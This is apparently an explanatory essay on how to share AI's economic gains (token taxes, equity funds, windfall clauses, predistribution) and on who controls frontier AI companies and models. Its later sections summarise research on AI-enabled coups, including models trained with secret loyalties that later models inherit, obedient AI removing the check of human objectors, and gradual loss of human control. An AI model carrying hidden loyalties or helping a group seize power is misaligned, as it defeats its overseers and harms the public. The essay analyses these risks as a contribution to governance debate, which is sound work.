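A government that cannot steer the technology can let employers use the customer-service model as they like and redistribute some of the gains afterwards. Suppose the labour share falls to 50% and the whole $1.2 billion becomes profit for employers and the company that sells the model. The government could tax that profit, tax the computing the model uses, own part of the companies or help its people become owners. Economists can estimate how much each method would raise and how much investment it would discourage, but somebody else has to decide who should pay and who should receive the money.

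### Taxes on profits, capital and computing

A 25% tax on the $1.2 billion would raise $300 million a year. That is $3,000 for each of the 100,000 customer-service workers, or $15 for each adult if the country has 20 million of them.

The country can only tax profit that companies report there. If a single foreign seller captures most of the gain, it reports that profit abroad. A tax on use is harder to avoid because the use takes place in the country. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American bill that would put an excise tax on the tokens AI models process and spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

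Who pays a token tax depends on competition between AI sellers. A seller that has no rivals and already charges as much as employers will pay has to absorb the tax. Sellers whose prices barely cover their costs because of competition will add the tax to their prices, and employers may then pass it on to callers. A tax that a legislature meant for AI companies could therefore end up being paid by callers.

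The best thing to tax may also change. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) reports a proposal by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, to study several such taxes. They think a token tax suits an economy in which people are still the main consumers. If AI systems themselves came to consume large amounts of resources, taxing chips and other hardware might work better, although it would discourage investment.

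*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options partly by who would pay, from data-centre operators and chip importers to employers that automate jobs. Some of the taxes are local, and they would raise nothing from data centres that are never built, which local voters may not want. According to *Will New Taxes on Data Centers Pay for Expanded Benefits?* (Weidinger, 2026), American voters considered 47 ballot measures on data centres in 2026. Most of the measures restricted construction, and the side in favour of allowing it won only in Harwood, a tiny town in North Dakota.

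Governments may need new taxes to keep their existing revenue. Anthropic (2026) points out in its June policy framework that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital, so revenue falls as a share of the economy when income moves from workers to owners. If the hypothetical country takes 30% of wages and 20% of profits, it collects $1.87 billion from the industry at a labour share of 60% and $1.80 billion at 50%. It therefore loses $72 million a year at a time when more of its people need help.

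### Cash dividends and the American Equity Fund

The simplest way to spend the revenue is to send everyone the same amount. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that would do this every year. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash, and the fund would distribute both to all adults. Each adult's payment is

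payment = 2.5% × value of the companies and land ÷ number of adults

With an illustrative base of $40 trillion, the levy would raise $1 trillion, or about $3,850 for each of 260 million adults. Today's base would be much larger, because American listed companies were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025 and Altman put private land at about $30 trillion in 2021. For a levy on AI companies alone, one can use the estimate behind Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public fund, which values half of the largest ones at $7 trillion.

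| What the levy covers | Base | Raised each year | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative base | $40 trillion | $1 trillion | $3,850 |
| Listed companies and private land | $100 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $9,600 |
| The same, after share prices halve | $65 trillion | $1.63 trillion | $6,250 |
| Listed companies only | $70 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $6,700 |
| Largest AI companies only | $14 trillion | $350 billion | $1,350 |
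| The same, after share prices halve | $7 trillion | $175 billion | $670 |

The payment depends even more on which companies the levy covers than on share prices. A levy on AI companies alone would pay about a seventh as much as the full levy, while halving share prices would cut the full payment by about a third. Including the country's children, for about 340 million people in all, would reduce the full payment from $9,600 to about $7,350 each.

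Share prices could well fall. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes share valuations in August 2026 as historically high and notes that past investment booms, from canals to the dot-com companies, often ended in a crash. Altman's earlier proposal in *American Equity*, to give each adult citizen a yearly share of the country's GDP, would have been steadier because GDP falls much less than share prices do in a bad year.

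The levy would also lower the value of the assets it taxes. Suppose a plot of land earns $5,000 a year and buyers want a return of 5%, so it sells for $100,000. If the owner must pay 2.5% of its value every year, buyers need it to earn 7.5%, and the price drops to about $66,700. If all the taxed assets fell by a third, the illustrative $3,850 would become about $2,560. Altman allowed for a fall of only 15%. Whoever owns the land when the government announces the levy bears the whole loss, because later buyers pay the lower price. It is a political question whether that is fair to a retired couple whose main asset is the land under their house.

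Some people fear that recipients would stop working. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman backed, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group that received $50 a month. This effect is modest, but the participants knew that the money would stop, and a permanent income might change their plans more. Economists can measure the lost hours, but that doesn't settle whether a mother's extra hour at home is a drawback of the scheme or a benefit.

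### Public funds in Alaska and Norway

A government that spends tax revenue as it arrives has none saved if the taxed industry declines. It can instead put the money in a fund and spend the returns, as two oil producers have done for decades.

Alaska set up its Permanent Fund in 1976, and the state's constitution requires it to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties there. Almost anyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year, including children, gets a yearly cheque. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 (Fortune, 2024) and $1,000 in 2025.

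A formula based on the fund's average income used to set the dividend. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget shortfall, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. Experts manage the fund's investments, but legislators decide how to divide the money. They now limit what they take from the fund to about 5% of its value a year and argue over how much of that should go to schools and roads and how much to dividends.

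Norway's parliament spends the country's oil money through the ordinary budget rather than sending people cheques. Huang and Manning note in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that Norway taxes oil profits at 78%. The state's oil revenue goes into a fund now worth about $2 trillion. Politicians agreed on a rule that lets the government spend the fund's expected real return over time, and in 2017 the government lowered its estimate of that return from 4% to 3%. For a population of 5.6 million, 3% of the fund is about $10,700 per person a year, roughly ten times Alaska's 2025 dividend.

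An Alaskan can see exactly what she gets and spend it as she likes, while a Norwegian has to trust parliament to spend her share well. But public services, unlike equal cheques, can help a sick person more than a healthy one. The choice between cheques and services depends partly on how well a country's government works, which economists can study, and partly on what its people want to do together.

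### Public stakes in AI companies

AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a public fund has to buy the shares, accept them as a gift or take them. This differs from oil, which belonged to the state before companies pumped it.

A bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the largest AI companies' stock, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, Fortune (2026) reported. The president would nominate seven commissioners to run the fund from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders's office expects the fund to pay out 5% a year at first, or more than $1,000 for each American.

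The 5% is optimistic. Large American companies pay dividends of a little over 1% of their market value, and some AI companies lose money and pay none. At 1.2%, a $7 trillion fund would receive $84 billion, or about $250 per person, and it would have to sell shares to pay more. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, will bear the losses if they lose value. The government would have spent nothing on the shares, but the public's dividend would still shrink.

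The LPE Project, a website on law and political economy, defends the tax because most of the cost would fall on shareholders, who can best afford it. That holds for an unexpected, one-time tax, but a government that has taken half of one industry's shares will struggle to convince the next industry's founders that it won't take theirs too. The Congressional Research Service says the companies could also challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

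The Trump administration has discussed voluntary gifts instead. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, reports industry estimates of 1% to 5% of each company. OpenAI might give 5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), though someone familiar with the talks called them very preliminary. At OpenAI's June valuation of about $850 billion, 5% is worth $42.5 billion, or about $160 per adult. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, every adult would get about $8 a year. Nolan observes that a gift this size costs the company relatively little and earns it a lot of political goodwill.

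Any stake gives the government a reason to want the companies to grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. A government with such a stake might hesitate to block a profitable model. In the customer-service case, when half of the gain went to owners abroad and the country ignored that half, the break-even probability of a serious failure was 3% a year. If the country owned a fifth of those foreign shares, its gain would rise from $0.6 billion to $0.72 billion and its break-even to 3.6%. Accepting that extra risk is reasonable, because the public would be richer. But ministers would see a dividend every year and might never see a disaster, so they could give the dividend too much weight. Norway largely avoids this problem because its oil fund may invest only abroad, in companies that Norway mostly does not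 regulate.

Public stakes can also be hard for the public to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that federal budget rules count share purchases as spending but make little provision for recording the returns, and the government's stakes in private companies appear in no public securities filings. Nolan adds that both the Sanders bill and the voluntary plan leave open how an AI dividend would reach households.

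### The windfall clause

Another way to share the gains is a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020. AI companies would make a binding commitment to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous relative to world output. Under a schedule like their illustrative one, a company would donate 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%.

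World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a company would start paying once its profit passed $120 billion. A company with $200 billion in profit would owe 1% of the $80 billion above that threshold, which is $800 million, or ten cents for each person on Earth. With $3 trillion in profit, it would owe about $371 billion, or $45 per person.

The clause is cheap to sign today because most directors think they will never have to pay much. But it does not share ordinary gains like the $1.2 billion, which are far below any such threshold. The company would also have a strong incentive to get out of the promise by the time it mattered. Huang and Manning expect that whoever controls the AI economy may by then be powerful enough to evade meaningful taxation, and that power may also let them evade a contract.

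OpenAI's history somewhat supports that worry. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything more going to its non-profit parent. In 2025, long before anyone reached the cap, it replaced the arrangement with ordinary shares. The non-profit received about 26% of the company, so it still benefits if profits become enormous, but it no longer gets everything above a limit.

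Even a company that kept its promise would have to decide who should get the money. It could give to the world's poorest people, to workers its products had displaced or to medical research. If the directors chose, a few people would run something like a global welfare budget, and those who depended on it could not vote them out.

### Owning capital before incomes diverge

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Sam Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, favour predistribution over relying on taxes or on promises to be fulfilled later. Predistribution means giving people skills and income-earning assets before inequality grows, instead of moving income afterwards. Their main argument is that if a country introduces a basic income only after the labour market has collapsed, the people who need it will have little bargaining power to keep it adequate. Their favourite precedent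 is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave returning American soldiers access to education, home loans and business loans.

The United States has made a small start. Under a tax law of July 2025, the government puts $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a real return of 5%, that becomes about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Anthropic wants to make the accounts permanent, extend them to young adults and workers exposed to AI, and let people draw on them for retraining. It also admits that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for job losses in the near future.

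A customer-service worker would need $900,000 in capital to replace a $36,000 salary with a yearly return of 4%. Providing that for all 100,000 workers would take $90 billion, which is equal to the entire productivity gain for 75 years. Wider ownership could make a real difference to someone who is five today, but a 45-year-old who loses her job next year needs income right away.

Whoever designs the scheme also has to decide who should become an owner. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* proposes making displaced workers the owners of the capital that replaced them. That seems to treat the people who lost their jobs fairly, but it leaves out the young person whom a call centre would have hired if it had not automated the work.

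Huang and Manning suggest that a trucking company might contribute shares to a public fund in return for regulatory approval of its driverless lorries. This should worry anyone who cares about safety, because if the customer-service company could do the same, it could buy approval even when it ought to fail the safety test. A government that likes the idea should at least make its safety decision before it starts to discuss shares.

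### What companies proposed and what governments did

The companies' own proposals have grown bolder. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that called for taxes on automation, a public wealth fund and safety nets that expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The fund would invest across the AI economy and pay returns directly to citizens. Tech Policy Press called its mechanisms vague. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents these ideas as early and exploratory, for people to choose among democratically.

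Anthropic ties the policies in its framework to the unemployment rate. It wants capital accounts and help for people who take lower-paid jobs even when unemployment is about 5%, longer unemployment benefits at about 10%, and new kinds of support if the rate passes its historical peaks. For that last stage, it lists token taxes, higher capital gains taxes, basic income and AI wealth funds as options without endorsing any. In a separate essay, Amodei went slightly further, writing that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably make long-term income support necessary.

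Unemployment is easy to measure, but it can understate the effects on workers. If the customer-service model eliminated 16,700 jobs in a country with 12 million workers, unemployment would rise by at most 0.14 percentage points. If it eliminated no jobs but pay stopped growing, the rate would not change. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and the labour share, but it doesn't specify the levels at which they should act.

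| Measure | Who proposed or made it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 accounts for newborns | US Congress | Law since July 2025 |
| 9.9% of Intel | Trump administration | Bought in August 2025 |
| £500 million AI venture fund | UK government | Launched in 2026 |
| US sovereign wealth fund | Executive order, February 2025 | Still only a plan in June 2026 |
| 50% of large AI companies' stock | Sanders | Introduced in June 2026, not passed |
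| Token tax | Bill in Congress | Not passed |
| Public wealth fund and automation taxes | OpenAI | Ideas for discussion |
| 5% of OpenAI | OpenAI | Preliminary talks in July 2026 |
| Capital accounts for all working-age adults | Anthropic | Not adopted |

Tom's Hardware reports that the government got its Intel shares by converting grants into equity, and that Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from chips sold to China in exchange for export licences. The February 2025 order, which American Action Forum discusses, referred to the country's long-term financial health. Of the measures governments adopted, only the accounts for newborns gave anything directly to individuals. The others support companies or bring money to the treasury, and none gives the public a share of a frontier AI company.

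### Hertz's objections

Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at University College London, doubts that cheques from AI wealth would make up for leaving its ownership unchanged. Owners seldom give up wealth voluntarily once they have it, she argues, and asking AI's owners to do so is like asking Victorian mill owners to invent the welfare state. Altman's reaction to the 50% plan fits her view. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders described him as "not enthusiastic". Yet Altman's own 2.5% levy, paid in new shares every year, would transfer half of the original owners' holdings in about 27 years. A better reply to Hertz is that taxes are compulsory, as Norway's 78% tax on oil companies is. But Norway claimed its oil before any company had grown rich from it, so the example also supports Hertz's view that waiting is dangerous.

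Most countries, Hertz continues, host no frontier AI company, so their workers may lose their jobs while the profits go to California or Shenzhen. These countries can tax the use of AI at home or buy shares in the companies abroad. A tax can bring retaliation, as Canada found in June 2025 when it dropped a tax on digital services to save its trade talks with the United States. Buying shares takes money that poor countries do not have.

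Hertz therefore proposes an International AI Dividend Fund. A modest levy on the largest AI and cloud companies' profits, or on their use of computing, would pay the countries that automation had hit hardest. A 2% levy on combined profits of $1 trillion would raise $20 billion. Somebody would have to decide what "hit hardest" means. Outsourcing employment in the Philippines is still growing, so a fund that compensated for past losses would pay the country nothing, though few countries have more to lose. Governments would also have to agree to the levy, and an earlier agreement on taxing multinationals failed. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to let governments tax part of the largest multinationals' profits where their customers live, but the treaty to do it never took effect. Hertz concedes that her fund would be imperfect and politically difficult.

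Her remaining objection is that an income is not the same as power or purpose. People can live comfortably on a payment and still have no say over the systems that produce it, so deciding who gets the companies' profits leaves open who controls the companies. Money does bring some power as long as employers need workers, because someone with $9,600 a year from elsewhere can turn down a bad job, and that makes employers treat workers better. Alaskans all receive the dividend and can all vote, yet the state halved it in a bad year.

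### Whether economists should set the rates

Economists know far more than legislators about who really pays a tax and how investors respond to it. Those who study optimal taxation have worked out a formula for the best rate. If sharing the gains is mostly about money, economists might seem the right people to decide how to do it.

Suppose a small rise in the profits tax makes owners pay one more dollar. The treasury gains that dollar but loses something as well, because owners invest less or move profits abroad. If profits fall by *e* per cent whenever the part that owners keep falls by 1%, the loss is *e* × *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the tax rate. The owners are also a dollar poorer, and society counts that loss as *g*, compared with 1 for a dollar that the government spends. The rate is right when the dollar gained equals the two losses:

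1 = *g* + *e* × *t*/(1 − *t*), which gives *t* = (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *e*)

| Weight on a dollar to owners (*g*) | Best rate if *e* = 0.25 | Best rate if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 17% |

Economists can estimate *e* from data, though they constantly argue about it. They cannot estimate *g* in the same way, because it expresses how much an owner's gain should matter. An adviser can raise the best rate from 50% to 67% either by finding that owners respond half as much as expected or by deciding that their gains don't matter at all. A government told only that "the best rate is 67%" cannot tell which the adviser did. In the customer-service case, half of the owners live abroad. If the country gives their gains a weight of zero and those of its own owners a weight of 0.5, the average, *g*, is 0.25, and with *e* at 0.5 the best rate is 60%.

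Some economists try to infer *g* from existing tax rates. If a country taxes profits at 50% and *e* is 0.5, its legislators have acted as if *g* were 0.5, so an adviser could use that weight for new taxes. This method is useful for showing legislators what their laws imply, but it is a poor substitute for their judgment because the existing rate may owe more to lobbying than to anyone's view of fairness.

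Once a political body has chosen the aims, however, experts may apply them more fairly than politicians would. Alesina and Tabellini's example of revenue sharing by officials is India's Finance Commission, a new one of which the president appoints every five years. In a 2003 paper for the World Bank, the economist Stuti Khemani compared the commission's transfers with those that national politicians controlled. The politicians' transfers went disproportionately to states governed by their own party, especially where the money could help the party win seats, while the commission's went more to states governed by other parties.

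But the commissioners also set the formula's weights. For 2021 to 2026, they gave 45% of the weight to how far a state's income fell below that of the richest states. The government had told them to use the 2011 census, whereas earlier commissions had relied mainly on the 1971 census. Southern states protested that this would punish them for reducing their birth rates, and the commissioners gave another 12.5% of the weight to success in reducing them. National politicians can also bypass the commission, because the constitution lets them raise some revenue through surcharges that they do not have to share with the states.

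## Who controls advanced systems

The hypothetical country's call centres will depend on a model that somebody else controls, however the country divides the $1.2 billion. "Control" covers several powers, which different people can hold. The company's owners receive its profits. Whoever chooses its board of directors can replace its managers. Whoever directs the model decides what it will do and refuse to do, through training and the instructions it gets in use. Whoever controls access decides who may use the model and can cut them off.

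In a small firm one owner has all four powers, but at the frontier AI companies they are divided among different parties. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. In June 2026 the US government, which owned no part of Anthropic, caused it to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

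### Why obedience raises the stakes

Much of safeguards engineering is meant to make models follow instructions reliably. This reliability makes a model more useful to anyone who controls it, including people with bad aims, and a model that always obeys will do whatever its controller wants. The better engineers do this part of their job, the more it matters who controls the model.

Human staff can refuse to take part in abuse or can expose it, and this check is lost when obedient machines do their work. If a government told customer-service workers to note which callers criticised it, some would refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Suppose a secret scheme needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a model does the work of 90 of them and never objects, that chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real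 people influence each other, so the figures are illustrative, but replacing possible objectors with obedient machines makes abuse easier to hide.

Developers can restore some of this check by training models to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controls the training can also remove the refusals. A model that refuses too readily also creates the danger the engineers were trying to prevent, because people can't correct it.

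### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so other people the company affects, such as a call-centre worker who loses her job, cannot.

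Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes who would control it. There are two special shares, neither of which carries any right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board, four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

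Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They still bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the offering, which closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

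#### Who can remove whom

A board can dismiss a chief executive, so the trust could in principle remove Dario Amodei by appointing directors willing to do it. But Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Executives and staff decide how to train the models and what the models will refuse.

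The trustees choose their successors by majority vote, and shareholders, employees and the public have no vote. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit. Before choosing a successor, the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is also less secure than it appears. Zinner notes that one of the four appointments needs a further approval. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that on October 7 the trust had still not replaced a director who resigned in May, and that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. That left three directors on each side, so the chief executive, whom the trust is supposed to be able to remove, held the deciding vote.

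Before the offering, nothing in the charter let other shareholders override the trust. The founders can now do so if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees hold a class of shares that gives them votes on a few matters but no right to profits. They lose those shares if they go to work for a rival, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

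The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then fill the three general seats, but slowly, because the board would split into three groups serving three-year terms. The trust would keep its four seats, and Mowshowitz concludes that it would then run the company. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

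#### The giving pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offering price. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, worth $139 billion. If all of them keep the pledge, they will give away about $112 billion and still own around 2% of the company.

The founders' special share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in how the company uses the special share. The pledges therefore barely reduce the founders' control, though they greatly reduce their wealth. The founders also decide which causes get the $112 billion, unless they let somebody else choose the recipients. Charities that hold shares cannot always vote them, because the filing includes two irrevocable proxies that let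 Dario Amodei vote the shares of charitable shareholders.

The pledges are still good evidence about motive, because people who mainly wanted money would not make them. The structure also protects the company from investors who might want it to cut corners on safety. However, a founder with no interest in money may still strongly want to decide how AI develops, and the pledges do not limit that ambition.

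### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI gives a single non-profit more formal power. Under the terms it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business and can remove any of them, even though it held slightly fewer shares than Microsoft, which had about 27%. The Foundation's safety committee can require the company to take precautions and stop it from releasing a model. On questions of safety, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

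Anthropic's trust has no such power over a release. To stop one, it would have to persuade directors it had appointed or replace them. But the OpenAI Foundation's independence depends on who sits on its board. In October 2025, nearly all of its directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, were also directors of the business, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the business's board. The attorneys general also get notice of significant changes. Because they answer to elected governments or directly to voters, the public has a little more say at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

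| Kind of control | Anthropic after its share sale | OpenAI on the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Public investors, Amazon, Google, founders and staff | Foundation, Microsoft, staff and other investors |
| Choosing the board | Trust elects four directors, founders' share decides three | Foundation appoints all directors |
| Directing the model | Managers and staff | Managers and staff, but the Foundation's safety committee can stop a release |
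| Access | The company, subject to government orders | The company, subject to government orders |

Legal powers can also fail when somebody uses them. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the right to choose the chief executive, but the company needed its staff and Microsoft's computing power to survive.

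Fortune (2026) discussed that episode alongside *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. Fortune counts only three companies that have ever had guardians of a mission who could override investors. Ben & Jerry's accused its owner, Unilever, of dismissing the brand's chief executive for supporting political activism. Three cases are too few for a general rule, but conflict has broken out at two of the companies, and Anthropic's arrangement has hardly been tested. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing suggests that Anthropic's founders and employees could now do by vote what OpenAI's staff did by threatening to resign.

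Suppliers also have power through their financing contracts. Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion at 9% interest to cover rent on chips. Google still had $10 billion of funding on offer after the share sale, subject to conditions. These contracts could matter more than votes if Anthropic ran short of money. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used them to pressure the company.

### The order of June 12

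On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US Commerce Department told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off all customers, and by the end of that Friday nobody outside the company could use either model.

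Export controls are rules on sending sensitive goods or knowledge abroad. American law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so an export order can apply inside an office in San Francisco. The order to Anthropic covered citizens of allied countries and the company's own foreign staff, according to Wheatley (2026), *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

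European customers lost access to the models at the same time as American ones, although no European government had taken part in the decision. Even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Europeans would still have lost access, and approval of both models by their own regulators would not have changed that.

Officials acted because they had found ways around the models' safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). If so, a quick suspension may have been sensible. But the government gave no specific details of its concern, according to *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Reuters, 2026), so outsiders could not judge whether the remedy fitted the problem. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the remedy disproportionate.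 A ban by nationality is also an odd remedy for weak safeguards, since American criminals can exploit them too.

Fable models were back in use by the autumn. Still, the order showed that the executive branch could withdraw a frontier model within a day, even though no American law required permission to release it.

The cost of such an order depends on how many workers customers have replaced with the model, so the foreign government gains leverage as employers cut staff. If the hypothetical country's employers have kept all 100,000 workers, losing the model reduces output from $7.2 billion to its original $6 billion. If they have cut their staff to 83,300, the remaining workers can produce only $5 billion without the model, and one call in six goes unanswered until employers can hire and train replacements.

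### Losing control without a malfunction

In all of these arrangements, the models can work exactly as their makers intend. Three arguments published in 2025 try to show that even then, control could become dangerously concentrated, or people could lose it altogether.

#### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films need audiences and actors. When AI can do these jobs better or more cheaply, institutions that don't use it lose to rivals that do. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to respond to them. People can still vote and shop, but they can no longer strike, and in time they may not understand the decisions AI systems make on their behalf.

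People's loss of control over the economy can then spread to politics. Companies that earn their money from AI can lobby for laws that favour AI, and those laws make it harder for voters to correct the economy. This can happen without anyone planning it, and people may eventually be unable to reverse it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied on the forum LessWrong that if engineers could cheaply align each system with its designers' intentions, he doubted that people would become powerless just because they were no longer needed. People with capable, loyal AI advisers could ask them where things were heading and how to avoid losing power. He was more worried that a few people would deliberately use AI to seize power.

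Kulveit and colleagues can answer that good advice does not solve a collective problem. Every fishing crew may know that fish are running out and still go out, because staying in port would only leave more for the others. This answer works against Greenblatt where competition is fierce and nobody can enforce an agreement. It is less persuasive within one country, where governments have often stopped such races, for example by banning child labour even though it gave each factory that used it an advantage.

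#### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, addresses Greenblatt's worry. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others sometimes refuse. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could seize power without their cooperation.

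Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly make the systems loyal to himself. Someone with access to training could give them a secret loyalty, which later models might inherit if the earlier ones helped build them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who might resist.

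The argument holds only if AI replaces people with guns and one group is well ahead of the others. Armies will not hand over that work as quickly as companies hand over programming, and rivals with similar systems could use them to detect and resist the attempt. At present no company is far ahead. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. But he also describes Anthropic's core plan as having AI improve AI, and if that works, a lead of a few months could become large before outsiders noticed.

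The political scientist Naunihal Singh found in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly join whichever side they expect to win, so plotters succeed by making victory look certain. Machines that simply obey their commander would remove the uncertainty about which side they will take. It would then be vital to know whose orders the machines accept, and a legislature can settle that before it buys them.

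#### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Economists use "resource curse" for the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people. A ruler who can live on oil revenue doesn't need an educated workforce to tax, and so has less reason to build schools or allow elections. Drago and Laine expect companies to automate junior jobs first and then work upwards. They argue that once governments and companies earn most of their income from AI, they will have the same weak incentive to invest in people.

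The customer-service industry shows how the treasury's dependence on taxing wages could change. At a labour share of 60%, with wages taxed at 30% and profits at 20%, the country collects $1.87 billion from the industry, 69% of it from wages. If the labour share fell to 5% and tax rates stayed the same, it would collect $1.48 billion, only 7% of it from wages. The treasury would still have about four-fifths of its revenue from the industry, but little financial reason to care whether the workers prospered.

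Governments also have non-financial reasons to look after their citizens, and the analogy with oil is weakest here. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic. Drago and Laine reply, correctly, that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. But this also means that a country with strong institutions now may escape the curse.

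Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no sign that it did. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and rulers started to receive most of the profit. If they are right, who gets the revenue matters more than its size, which is a reason to be wary of simply nationalizing AI companies.

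### Ways to spread control

Proposals about who controls advanced systems differ in the kind of control they affect. Drago and Laine want to give ordinary people AI tools of their own and to strengthen democratic institutions. Davidson and colleagues want models to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to audit them for secret loyalties, and several bodies to have access to the best systems. Other proposals would spread ownership or put a public body in charge.

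| Remedy | Control it spreads | What stays concentrated | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed ownership | A share of profits, and votes if the shares carry them | Direction of the model, access | Little |
| Public ownership | Profits and board seats | Power moves to whoever governs | Little |
| Licensing | A public say over release | Ownership, perhaps among fewer companies | Reduces it |
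| Open models | Direction and access | Computing power | Increases it |
| Guaranteed access | Access | Ownership, the board, direction | Depends on checks on users |

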